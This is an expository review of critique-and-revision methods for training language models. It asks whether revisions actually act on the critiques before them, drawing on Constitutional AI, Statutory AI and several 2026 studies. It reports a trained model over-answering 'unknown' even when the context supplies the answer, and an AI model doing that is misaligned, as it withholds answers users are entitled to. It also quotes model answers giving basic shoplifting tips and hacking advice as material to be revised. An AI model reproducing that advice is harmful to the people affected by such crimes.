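# Whether language model revisions act on the critiques that precede them

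## The critique-and-revision step and what following a critique means

Critique and revision is a technique for improving the output of a language model, a program that generates text. A model answers a prompt, a critic describes the answer's flaws in writing, and a reviser rewrites the answer. One model can do all three jobs. Some developers use the technique on an answer before a user sees it, and others use it in bulk and train a model on the rewritten answers. The best-known version, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), produces training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used it to train an assistant to handle harmful requests safely without any human labels of harm.

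The revision that follows a critique is usually better than the original answer, but the reviser might have produced much the same text without the critique. Whether the critique influences the revision matters for two reasons. First, the critique applies a general written rule to a particular answer, and if the reviser ignores it, better critiques won't improve the revisions or any model trained on them. Second, the critique looks like an explanation of the revision. Bai and colleagues tried leaving it out and saw no noticeable difference in harmlessness for their large models, but kept it because it "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process". A critique that has no influence on the revision provides no such transparency, and it would mislead anyone reading it to learn why the training data looks as it does.

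### From prompt to revision

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness alone, so it tended to go along with harmful requests. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait it, plus a larger number that a model had generated. In their running example, the prompt, *x*, is a user's request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The answer, *y*₀, gives the made-up advice to use an app called VeryEasyHack. A fixed instruction, the critique request, then directs the model to point out specific ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical, illegal and so on. The critique, *c*, is that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the revision request directs the model to rewrite the response to remove all such content. The revision, *y*₁, describes the hacking as an invasion of privacy, advises strongly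 against it and warns of legal trouble. The four symbols come from a later paper, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026).

The model that wrote the answer also writes the critique, so *c* is a self-critique. The model uses the conversation, the critique request and whatever it learned in training, without a reference answer or a human's notes. The same model then writes the revision with everything so far, including the critique, in its context.

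The revised answer can then replace *y*₀ for another round. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, or about 731,000 critiques in total. For each round, they drew one of sixteen principles at random. A principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one requesting a critique and the other a revision, usually on the same theme.

None of those critiques goes into the training set. The authors pair each original prompt with the revised answer, as if the model had answered that way at once, and fine-tune a pretrained model on these pairs (that is, they continue its training), along with ordinary helpful answers. They write in their overview that they use the final revision for each prompt, and in their methods section that they use the revisions from every round, but either way they leave out *y*₀ and *c*. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), a replication with the small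 open model Llama 3-8B, also pairs the initial questions with the final revised responses. In a further stage of the 2022 method, a model compares pairs of finished answers, and reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to give the kind of answer that was chosen. That stage doesn't use the critiques either, so a critique can affect the trained model only through the revision.

Dropping the critique may make training less effective, because the remaining pairs of prompt and revision are only demonstrations. In a post on teaching Claude the reasons behind good behaviour, Anthropic reported that training on demonstrations is often insufficient, and that its best interventions included teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others. The 2022 critiques probably would not have made good explanations, though, since Bai and colleagues found many of them inaccurate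 or overstated.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, keep the critique. They trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a draft, a critique of the draft and a final response in a single output, following principles supplied with the prompt. Readers can now see the critique, but no part of the training checks the final response against it. The reward covers format, length, whether the final response beats the draft, how the draft compares with the untrained model's answer, and how responses rank against one another. The researchers concede that their results can't rule out final responses "not faithful to the underlying reasoning".

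The 2022 loop is still in use outside its original setting. *Statutory AI* (2026), which proposes a rival method built on legal norms, ran the loop for four rounds to clean up answers, without any training. The loop's current role at Anthropic is less clear. Fortune (2026) described Claude as critiquing and revising its own responses during training. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that its approach "has evolved significantly" since 2023, and described Claude using the document to generate conversations, rankings of possible responses, and responses in line with the document's values. The 2022 paper prints its requests, worked examples and sample transcripts, so the question of whether revisions act on critiques is easiest to pose there.

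### Four questions about a critique

When people say that a revision "follows" its critique, they may have any of four questions in mind.

| Question | What one has to compare |
|---|---|
| Is the critique correct? | *c* with *x* and *y*₀ |
| Does the revision adhere to it? | *y*₁ with *y*₀ and the changes that *c* calls for |
| Does the revision causally depend on it? | *y*₁ with revisions of the same *y*₀ made from a different critique, or from none |
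| Does the named aspect improve? | *y*₁ with *y*₀, on the aspect that *c* names |

A reader can judge correctness before any revision exists. To judge adherence, the reader lists the changes that *c* calls for and checks for each one in *y*₁. To judge targeted improvement, the reader rates one aspect, such as legality, in both answers.

Causal dependence is harder to establish because it can't be determined from a single transcript. When the prompt, the answer and the revision request are fixed, the reviser assigns some probability to every possible revision, *P*(*y*₁ | *x*, *y*₀, *c*). The revision depends on the critique to the extent that these probabilities shift when someone changes or removes *c*. Bai and colleagues generated their texts with random sampling, so two revisions from the same critique could differ in wording. One difference between a revision with a critique and a revision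 without it is therefore weak evidence of dependence, and a test needs many samples from each condition, or average scores.

In the wifi example, the critique is correct but incomplete. The revision addresses both of its points, privacy and illegality, and is clearly better on both. It also repeats the phrase "an invasion of their privacy" word for word, which suggests that the reviser took some wording from the critique. But the most important edit removes VeryEasyHack, an app the critique doesn't mention. An instruction to remove illegal content is enough to explain that deletion.

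A revision can follow a critique under one of the four answers but not under another. Suppose a bread recipe lacks an oven temperature, the critique points this out, and the reviser is asked to make the recipe complete. The new version gives a temperature, so it adheres to the critique. But it doesn't depend on the critique, because any competent attempt at a complete recipe would include a temperature anyway. Now suppose a critique says that the opening paragraph of a letter of complaint is too long. If the reviser leaves the opening alone but corrects a wrong purchase date and cuts an insult, the letter improves even though the revision doesn't adhere to the critique. A critique can also have an effect that nobody would call following it, as when a remark expressing alarm about one sentence leads the reviser to refuse the whole request.

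Evaluations of this technique often report overall improvement, which answers none of the four questions. Researchers usually measure it with a preference model or a model judge. A preference model is trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to score single answers, with higher scores for the kind preferred in those comparisons. A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score answers or choose between them. Bai and colleagues used a preference model trained on human comparisons and found that harmlessness scores rose with each successive revision. *Statutory AI* used two model judges, and according to both, the 2022 loop cut the models' vulnerability to harmful prompts by at least 42 percentage points. These large effects come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the critiques contributed. Model judges can also favour some responses more often than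 people do. Bell and colleagues found that their judge preferred their method's responses in 91.3% of comparisons, against 85.3% for the majority of human annotators.

The same gap appears in definitions of success. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write the revision as a function of the answer and the critique, *f*(*y*, critique), but hold that Constitutional AI succeeds only when *R*(*f*(*y*)) > *R*(*y*), where *R* is an alignment score. The inequality omits the critique, so a reviser that never read the critique could meet the condition every time.

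In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model refines them. The filter keeps a critique only if the refined answer is correct and the critique is also judged relevant and useful as guidance. The second check is there because correctness alone might let through critiques "not actually responsible for the improvement". It helps filter out vague and irrelevant critiques, but a relevant critique can still pass when the stronger model would have made the same correction on any second attempt. Ruling that out would require having the stronger model try again without the critique.

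Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the questions. Their judge reads *x*, *y*₀, *c* and *y*₁ together and scores separately how valid the critique is, how closely the reviser followed it and how much the aspect it addressed improved. The judge also checks that the critique and revision stay faithful to the original instruction. These scores can't measure dependence, because the judge sees only the revision that the reviser actually wrote, so Kim and colleagues tested dependence in a separate experiment by swapping the critiques.

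### Two routes from request to revision

Bai and colleagues describe the model as revising its answer "in light of the critique", but none of their sixteen revision requests mentions the critique. They are instructions to, for example, remove harmful content, make the answer suitable for children, or leave no trace of gender bias. A model can produce a good revision by making the changes proposed in the critique. It can also satisfy the request completely without using the critique, by reading the request and *y*₀ and removing whatever it can itself recognise as harmful.

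For some principles, the critique addresses something other than what needs changing. One critique request is to discuss whether the human is trying to bait the assistant and whether the attempt worked, but the paired revision request is only for a version that says nothing harmful. Three other critique requests call for the strongest argument that the answer was at fault, which encourages overstatement. A reviser that followed such a critique completely would probably overcorrect, so ignoring part of it may improve the revision.

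The worked examples in the prompt don't settle the matter either. Bai and colleagues included five of them because the model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision was due, or the reverse. In one, about general relativity, the revision addresses each doubt raised in the critique. In another, a user wants to burn down a house for the insurance. One of the critique's objections is that the answer left out the physical dangers of arson, but the revision leaves them out too. In two more examples, the critique contains no objections and the revision repeats the answer unchanged. The model may be following the critique in these cases, but a model that revised the answer directly, without using the critique, would do the same because it would find nothing harmful to remove.

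Self-critique makes the two routes especially hard to tell apart. The same model, with the same knowledge, writes both the critique and the revision, and the paired requests for them usually share a theme. If the model can name a flaw when asked for a critique, it can often find that flaw when asked for a rewrite. The critique and revision will then agree because they have a common source, even if the critique had no effect on the revision.

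A revision prompt can be worded to leave less room for ignoring the critique. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) instructs the reviser to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique below" and supplies the critique as a structured record with a list of required changes. But the same prompt contains a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which a reviser could follow without using the list. As in the 2022 method, the training data consists of the prompt and the revised answer.

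Whether the critic has information the reviser lacks matters more than any choice of wording. If the critic has the solution to a problem and the reviser can't find its own error, the reviser can't correct the answer on its own, so a corrected answer is good evidence that the critique led to the correction. A reviser that properly uses such a critique may still gain nothing from a self-critique, which contains only what the same model could have worked out while revising.

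## Constitutional AI's critiques compared with its revisions

### Four rounds on one prompt

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues print a full run of their procedure on one prompt, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first answer recommends going when the store is busy, taking small things such as candy, gum and batteries, avoiding items with security tags, and being polite to the staff if the theft goes wrong. A model with 52 billion parameters, trained only to be helpful, wrote this answer and all four critiques and revisions, so the critiques drew on no knowledge that was unavailable for the revisions. The transcript doesn't show which principle applied in each round.

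| Round | Named in the critique | Fixed | Left alone | Changed unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practical advice for a crime; encouragement to steal; the choice of cheap items | All of the advice and encouragement | Nothing | New suggestion of assistance programs and food banks |
| 2 | No fault; the answer is "perfect" | Nothing to fix | Nothing to leave | "Against the law" becomes "illegal"; a phrase about the cost of groceries |
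| 3 | No statement that theft is illegal; no mention of harm to society; discouragement too weak | New mention of harm; a plea not to commit a crime | Harm to society as such | New mention of harm to the thief |
| 4 | Legal talk too intense for young children; no plain statement that stealing is wrong; more encouragement to seek assistance | Legal talk gone; "Stealing is wrong" | The advice on assistance, which was already there | New closing line about ethical and respectful behaviour |

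The first critique is right on the main point, since the answer gave practical help with a crime, but its details are weaker. It objects that stealing cheap items can harm "lower income communities and store employees", which seems to imply that stealing expensive items would be better. It also credits the answer with warning against getting caught, when the answer actually explained how to avoid it. These weaknesses don't affect the revision, which deletes the whole guide and so removes everything the critique objected to, whether or not the objections were sound. Nothing in the critique calls for the food banks mentioned in the revision, though one of the sixteen revision requests does direct the model to move the conversation in a positive direction.

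In the second round, the critique contains only praise, but the reviser still makes two small edits to the answer. One changes "unethical and against the law" to "unethical and illegal", which is the critique's wording, so even praise may have influenced the revision. The other adds that the programs and food banks would help cover the cost of groceries, which was already clear.

In the third critique, the model asks for a statement that theft is illegal, although the answer already contained one and the model had praised it for that a round earlier. The revision moves "illegal" to the front of the sentence. The critique's other two requests were more substantive, and the revision meets both, at least roughly. The answer now says that theft causes "harm to others and yourself", and it ends by asking the user not to commit a crime. This plea is modest evidence that the critique had an effect,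 because an instruction to remove harmful content gives no reason to add a plea when no harmful content is left.

The fourth critique is about young children, although nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is a child. This objection almost certainly came from one of the sixteen critique requests, which covers content inappropriate for young children. The critique also objects to a discussion of legal consequences, but the answer had only stated that theft is illegal and a crime. The revision follows the critique closely, removing every reference to the law and opening with the critique's phrase "stealing is wrong". It then adds advice that isn't in the critique, to always act ethically and respectfully towards others, and drops the explicit advice against stealing.

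The fourth revision of the answer about shoplifting is written as if for a child and omits the legal point stressed in the third critique. The second revision was arguably better. If Bai and colleagues trained only on final revisions, as they state in their overview, a new model would have learned from the fourth.

### Kinds of mismatch

Comparing critiques and revisions in this way turns up five kinds of mismatch.

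- The critic names a fault that the answer doesn't have, such as the missing statement that theft is illegal.
- The critic names a real fault and the reviser leaves it alone. The grocery transcript has no clear case, but the physical dangers missing from the 2022 arson example are one.
- The reviser acts on a point only in part. Harm to society became harm to other people and the thief.
- The reviser makes an unrequested change, as with the food banks and the closing line about respect.
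- The revision contains a regression. The fourth one drops the statement that theft is illegal.

These cases can't be combined into a single score for how well a reviser follows critiques. Ignoring a critique is good revising only when the fault it describes is imaginary. The regression in round four came from doing what the critic asked, so that revision would score high on a count of points addressed. The most useful sentence in all four revisions, the one about food banks, began as a change the critic hadn't requested.

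This transcript fits Bai and colleagues' general impression of their samples. They judged that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the first revision "almost always removed most aspects of harmfulness" and later revisions made only minor improvements. They based this on reading samples and give no counts, so "often" could mean a wide range of rates. Their preference model's harmlessness scores rose across revisions, which suggests the later ones helped more than that impression implies, but scores for helpfulness alone fell. They warn that such scores are less reliable at high values.

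If inaccurate critiques are common and failed first revisions are rare, many good revisions must follow inaccurate critiques. Perhaps the reviser needs only a critique's main point, and the first grocery critique was right that the answer helps with a crime. Or perhaps the reviser detects the harm without the critique. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Whether the principle shapes the revision

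The fourth grocery round suggests that a principle can change a revision considerably, since the principle is the only plausible source of the young children. But the paired revision request asks for a version more suitable for children, and that alone could have led the reviser to simplify its language. The removal of the word "illegal" is easier to trace to the critique. A principle can therefore influence a revision even when the critique contributes little.

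Nine of the sixteen critique requests presuppose a fault. Three ask for the strongest argument against the answer, one asks for the strongest argument for how it could improve, and five direct the model to list ways in which the answer is, or may be, harmful or objectionable, without allowing that it may be neither. Because the procedure draws a principle independently in each round, a prompt had about a 92% chance of being assigned at least one of the nine in rounds two to four, by which point the first revision had usually removed most of the harm. A model that follows such a request will criticise even a clean answer, which probably accounts for some of the overstatement that Bai and colleagues noticed.

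Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles in the pool and found no significant difference in the revisions' harmlessness scores. In a caption they report that a larger pool made the revisions more diverse, but in the main text they say only that they expected this and hadn't studied it quantitatively.

The flat scores show that a larger pool of general principles was no better than a smaller one at raising average harmlessness on these prompts, but they don't show that the principles don't matter. Each round used one principle regardless of the pool's size, so a larger pool changed which instruction a revision might receive, not how many it received. Bai and colleagues describe many of the sixteen principles as quite similar, so two different draws would often have amounted to the same instruction. The score also measures harmlessness as a whole, so a principle about gender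 bias could work perfectly on the few answers that contained any and hardly change the average. Testing a single principle would mean revising the same answers under that principle and under a different one, then rating both sets of revisions on the aspect the tested principle names.

*C3AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect such a test to find differences. It compared principles by how well they matched people's choices between responses. The weakest group, which covered AI neutrality, content caution and cultural sensitivity, did only 39% better than random guessing. Principles about ethics and rights did considerably better, although both groups came mainly from Anthropic's constitution. Yet cutting that constitution down to its least redundant principles hardly changed its overall score, which was 0.459 compared with 0.455 for the full set. The overall score can therefore stay almost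 the same even when individual principles differ greatly. These figures measure how well principles pick out responses that people like, and a principle could be good at that and still produce poor critiques.

### Legal norms against constitutional principles

*Statutory AI* appears to show that the content of the norms matters a great deal. In place of the 2022 principles, the researchers used articles of the French Penal Code, and they compared the two methods on 1,000 adversarial prompts, many of which disguise what the user is after. Under both methods, the model that wrote an answer also criticised and revised it. GPT-5, acting as judge, found these shares of the answers harmful:

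| Model | Original answers | After revision with constitutional principles | After revision with legal norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second judge, found more harmful answers in every condition but also favoured the legal method for all three models.

The two methods also differed in how they selected norms for the critic. Before any critique, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each prompt into one or more of five themes (discrimination, confidential information, abuse of vulnerable people, violence and fraud), and the critic received the articles for those themes. Under the 2022 method, the critic received principles at random. The articles therefore indicated what kind of harm the legal critic should look for, and for Mistral and Qwen that information came from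 another model. The researchers write that success depends mainly on identifying the harmful content correctly, and they credit the sorting step with ensuring this. They also excluded every prompt that fitted none of the themes, for which the legal method would have had no articles.

The revision requests also differed. The legal request tells the reviser to take the critique into account, which none of the 2022 requests does. It also prohibits anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context" and calls for an empathetic and educational tone. Harmful requests are often framed as fiction, so the instruction about fiction could explain much of the legal method's advantage. In one comment quoted in the paper, GPT-5 praises a legal revision because it "refrained from continuing the harmful scenario". The 2022 method used worked examples and four rounds, while the legal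 method used no examples and a single round. The extra rounds were not necessarily an advantage, since in the grocery transcript the fourth round undid part of the third.

Citing the law in a revised answer is poor evidence that the law changed the answer. The revision request encourages the reviser to refer to the relevant articles, so a citation may show only that the reviser followed this instruction. For confidential information, the critic received a single article, which covers people entrusted with such information through their position or work. If the critic cites it against a user who has no such role and wants a stranger's medical records, the critique is wrong in law, but the reviser is still right to withhold the records and would very likely have done so without the article. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to favor explicit legal grounding when it acted as judge, so a citation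 could improve its assessment of an answer without making the answer safer.

The researchers do not establish whether the theme names alone would work as well as the full articles. They mention preliminary evidence that the articles help, particularly with smaller or more vulnerable models, but give no figures. A cleaner comparison would use the same sorting step, revision request and number of rounds for both methods and change only the norms. There is also little evidence on whether the safer answers stayed useful. The judges were supposed to account for usefulness in a separate comparison score, but in every condition that score is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so it adds no information.

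### Deciding whether to revise at all

The 2022 procedure prompts the model to revise its answer after every critique, even one that calls the answer perfect. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first has the model score its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle in a constitution. The model then critiques and revises the answer only if at least one score falls below a threshold, set at 3. Skipping needless revisions saves computation and avoids damaging good answers. The model also sees all the principles together. In the grocery run, by contrast, the critique that called for mentioning the law and the one that called for removing it were probably based on different principles, and the model did not have to weigh one demand against the other when writing either critique.

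Bell and colleagues' later method trains a model to draft, criticise and revise in a single output. It replaces the scores with brief reasoning and one word, REVISE or KEEP. In one of their examples, the draft gives general advice about choosing a phone. According to the reasoning, the draft respects three named principles and its remaining issues are too minor to justify a revision, so the verdict is KEEP. In the other example, the draft flatly refuses to help with separatist activities. The reasoning describes the refusal as safe but "overly limited", and the verdict is REVISE. The critique then recommends keeping the refusal and adding peaceful, lawful alternatives. The revision keeps the refusal and suggests community forums, educational campaigns and taking part in democratic processes. Every change follows from the critique except a closing offer of further guidance.

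The decision always has an effect, since KEEP makes the draft the final answer and REVISE leads to a new text. Reasoning that cites three principles and changes nothing, as in the phone example, therefore still serves its purpose. After REVISE, however, the model can cite principles in its critique and then write a revision that they did not influence.

After training, the models rarely chose KEEP. They had first learned to imitate decisions, critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1, a larger model, and the researchers had discarded enough KEEP examples to make two-thirds of that set REVISE. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a revision was rewarded if it beat the draft and penalized if it lost, while KEEP earned nothing in this part of the score. A model whose revisions usually win therefore does best here by always revising. The paper gives revision rates for four of the five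 models, which revised between 91.2% and 100% of their drafts after training, compared with 21.0% to 98.7% with prompting alone. Qwen3.8-27B went from revising about a fifth of its drafts to revising all of them, including any good ones. Many of the test prompts were deliberately difficult, though, so a lot of drafts may have needed work.

The final answers did improve. On principles that the models hadn't met in training, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge preferred the trained models to the same models prompted to follow the process without training, with win rates from 66.8% to 86.9%. Explicit violations of principles fell by between 2.65 and 5.36 percentage points in four of the five models and didn't change significantly in Qwen. Part of the gain may come from revising more often. When Bell and colleagues looked only at cases where both versions had chosen REVISE, Qwen's win rate dropped from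 82.2% to 64.6%, and the larger Olmo model's dropped from 84.5% to 58.6%, which is too close to 50% to count as a clear win. Tulu-3-8B's fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%, so for that model the revised answers themselves seem to have improved.

The judge is a weak point in this comparison. Its choice matched that of most human annotators on only 60.7% of the 28 items that compared a trained model with a prompted one, though the annotators also preferred the trained model overall. Agreement was 96.6% when the trained model was compared with an untrained model that had the principles in its prompt but no revision step.

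In the same paper, Bell and colleagues tested more directly whether the principles matter, using BBQ, a social bias test with questions about people from different social groups. Some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". They gave a trained and an untrained model one constitution with instructions to choose people by stereotype, and another with instructions to avoid this and go by the context. On the questions without enough information, the trained model was correct 98.2% of the time under the stereotyping constitution and 97.0% under the other. The untrained model's accuracy depended far more on the constitution, at 4.5% and 92.4% respectively.

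The trained model rightly resisted an instruction to stereotype, but it also failed to follow the better constitution. On questions where the context supplied the answer, it was correct only 5.4% of the time under the constitution that told it to use the context, and 80.0% of the time with no constitution. It had become too ready to answer "unknown", whichever constitution it was given. The scores cover only final answers, so the drafts may have had this fault before any critique or revision.

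## Revising with and without a critique

The simplest way to test whether a revision depends on its critique is to give the same model the same prompt and answer twice, once with the critique and once without it, and compare the two revisions. In practice, researchers do this for many answers and compare average scores.

Comparing average scores reveals only some of the ways revisions can depend on critiques. If revisions with critiques score higher than revisions without them, including the critiques made a difference. If the averages match, the critiques may still have changed every revision, by helping some and harming others or by changing things the score doesn't cover. A null result therefore shows that the critiques didn't raise the average score, but not that the reviser ignored them.

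The result also depends on what remains when the tester removes the critique. Writing a critique lets a model reason more before it revises, and direct revision removes that reasoning along with the critique. Some newer prompts make the critique difficult to remove cleanly. Bell and colleagues used one that asks for critique and revision in a single output and also supplies the self-evaluation that led the model to revise, so deleting the critique would leave much of its content in the prompt. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a critic to help train a student model, and its condition without the critique still gives the student the correct answer. That comparison therefore measures only what the description of the errors adds to the answer.

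### Self-critiques in 2022 and 2023

Bai and colleagues ran the removal test on models of several sizes. They had each model revise its responses both after critiquing them itself and directly, without a critique, then scored both kinds of revision with the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. For small models, the critiqued revisions scored as more harmless. In the main text, they report no noticeable difference for large models.

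The paper describes this result differently in the chart caption, the main text, and the introduction. According to the caption, large models perform similarly with and without critiques, "though critiques are always slightly better". That fits the main text if the advantage was too small to matter. The introduction goes further, listing as a contribution that critiques improve harmlessness compared with direct revision, without mentioning model size. Anyone who read only the introduction would expect critiques to help the largest models, but the experiment found little benefit for them.

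Bai and colleagues also compared only the revisions. They used critiqued revisions in the rest of their work, so they didn't find out whether an assistant trained on direct revisions would have behaved differently.

Small models may have gained because finding a fault and fixing it are easier as separate steps. *CriticGen* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained a model of 4 billion parameters to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and then a rewritten answer. The rate at which rewriting improved the answer was 73.54 with all of these parts, 60.48 when the training left out the reason and 61.57 when it left out the suggestion. Leaving out a part changed both what the model learned and what it had to work from when rewriting, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

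Earlier in 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported a different pattern in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds "in the video game Minecraft". The researchers trained a single model on human demonstrations of answering, criticising, rating critiques as helpful or not, and revising with and without a critique. The same model wrote the critiques and the revisions, so the critiques couldn't draw on knowledge that the reviser lacked.

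Critiqued revision appeared to beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Larger models improved their answers with either kind of revision, while smaller models gained little or nothing. When the smaller models could not keep the original answer, they were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques. So critiques helped the small models in one study but not in the other. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a reviser can often make an answer harmless by deleting parts of it, but may need to find a missing fact in the passage to fix a summary.

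The results are noisy, but they give some evidence that the revisions depend on the critiques. Selecting better critiques seemed to improve the revisions, even though the original answers and the reviser stayed the same. If the revisions did not depend on the critiques, this selection would have made no difference.

Selecting from eight critiques takes more computation, though, and gives the model more chances to find the main flaw than a single direct revision does. Saunders and colleagues therefore also had the model write eight direct revisions and keep the one it rated least likely to contain a flaw. Direct revision looked stronger in this comparison, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation might do better to generate more revisions than more critiques. The researchers also found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't put into critiques. A direct revision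 may use some of that knowledge, which would help explain why an ordinary self-critique added so little.

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, cite both 2022 papers as showing that the largest model did better with direct revision than with self-critiques. This is wrong about Bai and colleagues' results, because according to their caption critiqued revisions did slightly better at every size. It is partly right about Saunders and colleagues' results. Their largest models did better with selected critiques than with one direct revision, and direct revision appeared to do better only with eight attempts. Akyürek and colleagues also attribute to both papers the explanation that larger models' answers are harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues did find this, but they also found that models' ability to criticise their own answers grew faster with size than the difficulty did.

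The experiments in *RL4F* give better evidence against self-critiques. The researchers had a version of GPT-3 sort lists of words alphabetically, and it got about 64% of them exactly right. Direct revision, which used the fixed comment "Improve the answer." in place of a critique, raised this to 65.9%. When the same model wrote critiques and revised from them, accuracy fell to 21.6%. The reviser clearly depended on those critiques and would have done better without them. However, the prompt for self-critiques contained only the sorted list, without the original words, so the critic couldn't detect a missing word. A later GPT-3 version reached 58.6% with its own critiques, still below the starting accuracy.

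### Feedback from someone who knows the error

According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. The removal test should therefore give a clearer result when the critic can locate the error.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran the test under those conditions. They started with 500 hard queries, including programming, mathematics and logic problems, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with a different kind of error, such as a reversed cause and effect, a missing detail, a wrong name or number, or an inverted logical condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts is missing the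 condition that checks for inactivity, so it would delete every account. For each flawed answer, Gemini also wrote a short, casual comment in the style of a user, saying how to fix the error.

The large reviser was again Gemini 3 Flash, and the small one was Qwen3-8B. When Gemini 3 Flash revised, the critic was the same model, and its only advantage was that it had planted the error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the flawed answer, the feedback and one revision, and judged whether the revision addressed the feedback, even when the reviser had never seen it.

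The researchers also used 1,000 cases from real conversations, with feedback from the users themselves. They kept only comments that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. These users knew what they wanted, but some of their comments gave no correction, and addressing a comment didn't guarantee a correct answer. The judge was also much less reliable on these cases. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

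This table gives the percentage of cases in which the revision addressed the feedback, and two figures calculated from those rates. The paper's main text and its results table give different results for the small reviser on planted errors, so this table includes both. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model that the researchers tested on about 400 cases.

| Reviser and data | With feedback | Without | Difference | Share of the "with" rate reached without feedback | Share of unaided misses recovered (net) |
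|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% | 9.3 points | 90% | 68% |
| Small, planted errors (main text) | 77.9% | 42.7% | 35.2 points | 55% | 61% |
| Small, planted errors (results table) | 80.8% | 49.2% | 31.6 points | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, planted errors | 54.7% | 48.5% | 6.2 points | 89% | 12% |
| Large, real conversations | 89% | 70% | 19 points | 79% | 63% |
| Small, real conversations | 53% | 26% | 27 points | 49% | 36% |

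The large reviser fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. About nine-tenths of its success with feedback (86.3/95.6) would therefore have happened anyway, and the feedback accounts for the remaining 9.3 points. In the real conversations, the judge found that 70% of the large reviser's unaided revisions addressed comments the model had never read. An "addressed" rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a reviser acts on feedback unless it is compared with the rate for revisions made without feedback.

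The large reviser acted on the feedback but improved little because it had fewer errors left to fix than the small one. On its own it missed 13.7% of the planted errors, and with feedback it fixed 68% of those, or 9.3 percentage points. The small reviser fixed a little over 60% of the errors it had missed, so the two were about equally responsive to feedback on planted errors. GPT-OSS-20B also improved little, even though it missed about half of the errors on its own. It still missed most of those after receiving feedback that specified what to change.

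Kim and colleagues gave identical critiques to different revisers and found that larger revisers improved their answers more. They measured improvement from the original answer, which includes whatever a reviser would have fixed without a critique. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured it from the revision made without a critique. A large reviser can easily improve more over the original answer but less over that revision, so the two sets of results are compatible.

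The difference between these recovery rates is a net figure. A gap of 9.3 points in 2,000 cases is 186 errors, but the large reviser fixed 205 errors only with feedback, so it must have fixed about 20 others only without it. Each condition also included only one revision per case, and the reviser might have fixed some of the 205 errors on a second attempt without feedback. The number of individual revisions that depended on the feedback is therefore less certain than the average difference.

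The condition without feedback included a kind of self-critique. The reviser had to identify gaps, inaccuracies or shifts of tone in the original answer before writing the improved version. That analysis may have contributed to the 86.3%. The study measures how much outside feedback adds when the reviser has already looked for faults itself, and it can't show what would happen without that step.

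Some of the benefit didn't require a description of the error. On a smaller sample, the researchers replaced the full feedback with a blunt remark that the answer was wrong. This raised the large reviser's rate by 3.4 points and the small one's by 10.3, roughly a third of the gain from being told the fix. Perhaps the remark made the reviser search more thoroughly. However, the large reviser's rate for reversed causes and effects fell from 84.8% to 79.6%.

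How much of an improvement comes from merely revising again varies with the task. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026), GPT-5 refined an analysis of qualitative data, either with instructions to take a particular analytical perspective or with the same prompt minus the perspective. On one dataset, the score for matching codes (short labels for the data) rose from 23.6% to 32.3% after revision without a perspective and to 46.9% with the best perspective, so revising again accounted for 37% of the full gain. On a second dataset, where the scores were 47.4%, 59.0% and 65.5%, it accounted for 64%. A perspective isn't a critique of a particular answer, but the same comparison can measure how much a critique adds to revising again.

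An overall quality score could have hidden most of the effect of the user feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not see the feedback, compared the large reviser's two revisions of each answer with planted errors. It preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%. That preference might be fair where both revisions had fixed the error and the one made without feedback was better written, but in the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. In the equivalent cases from real conversations, it did so 34% of the time.

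Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the judge favours stylistic polish, which was more common in the unaided revisions, and that models judge badly when they can't find the error themselves. To test the second idea, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one made with feedback was correct. Gemini chose the correct revision in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% where it had needed the feedback.

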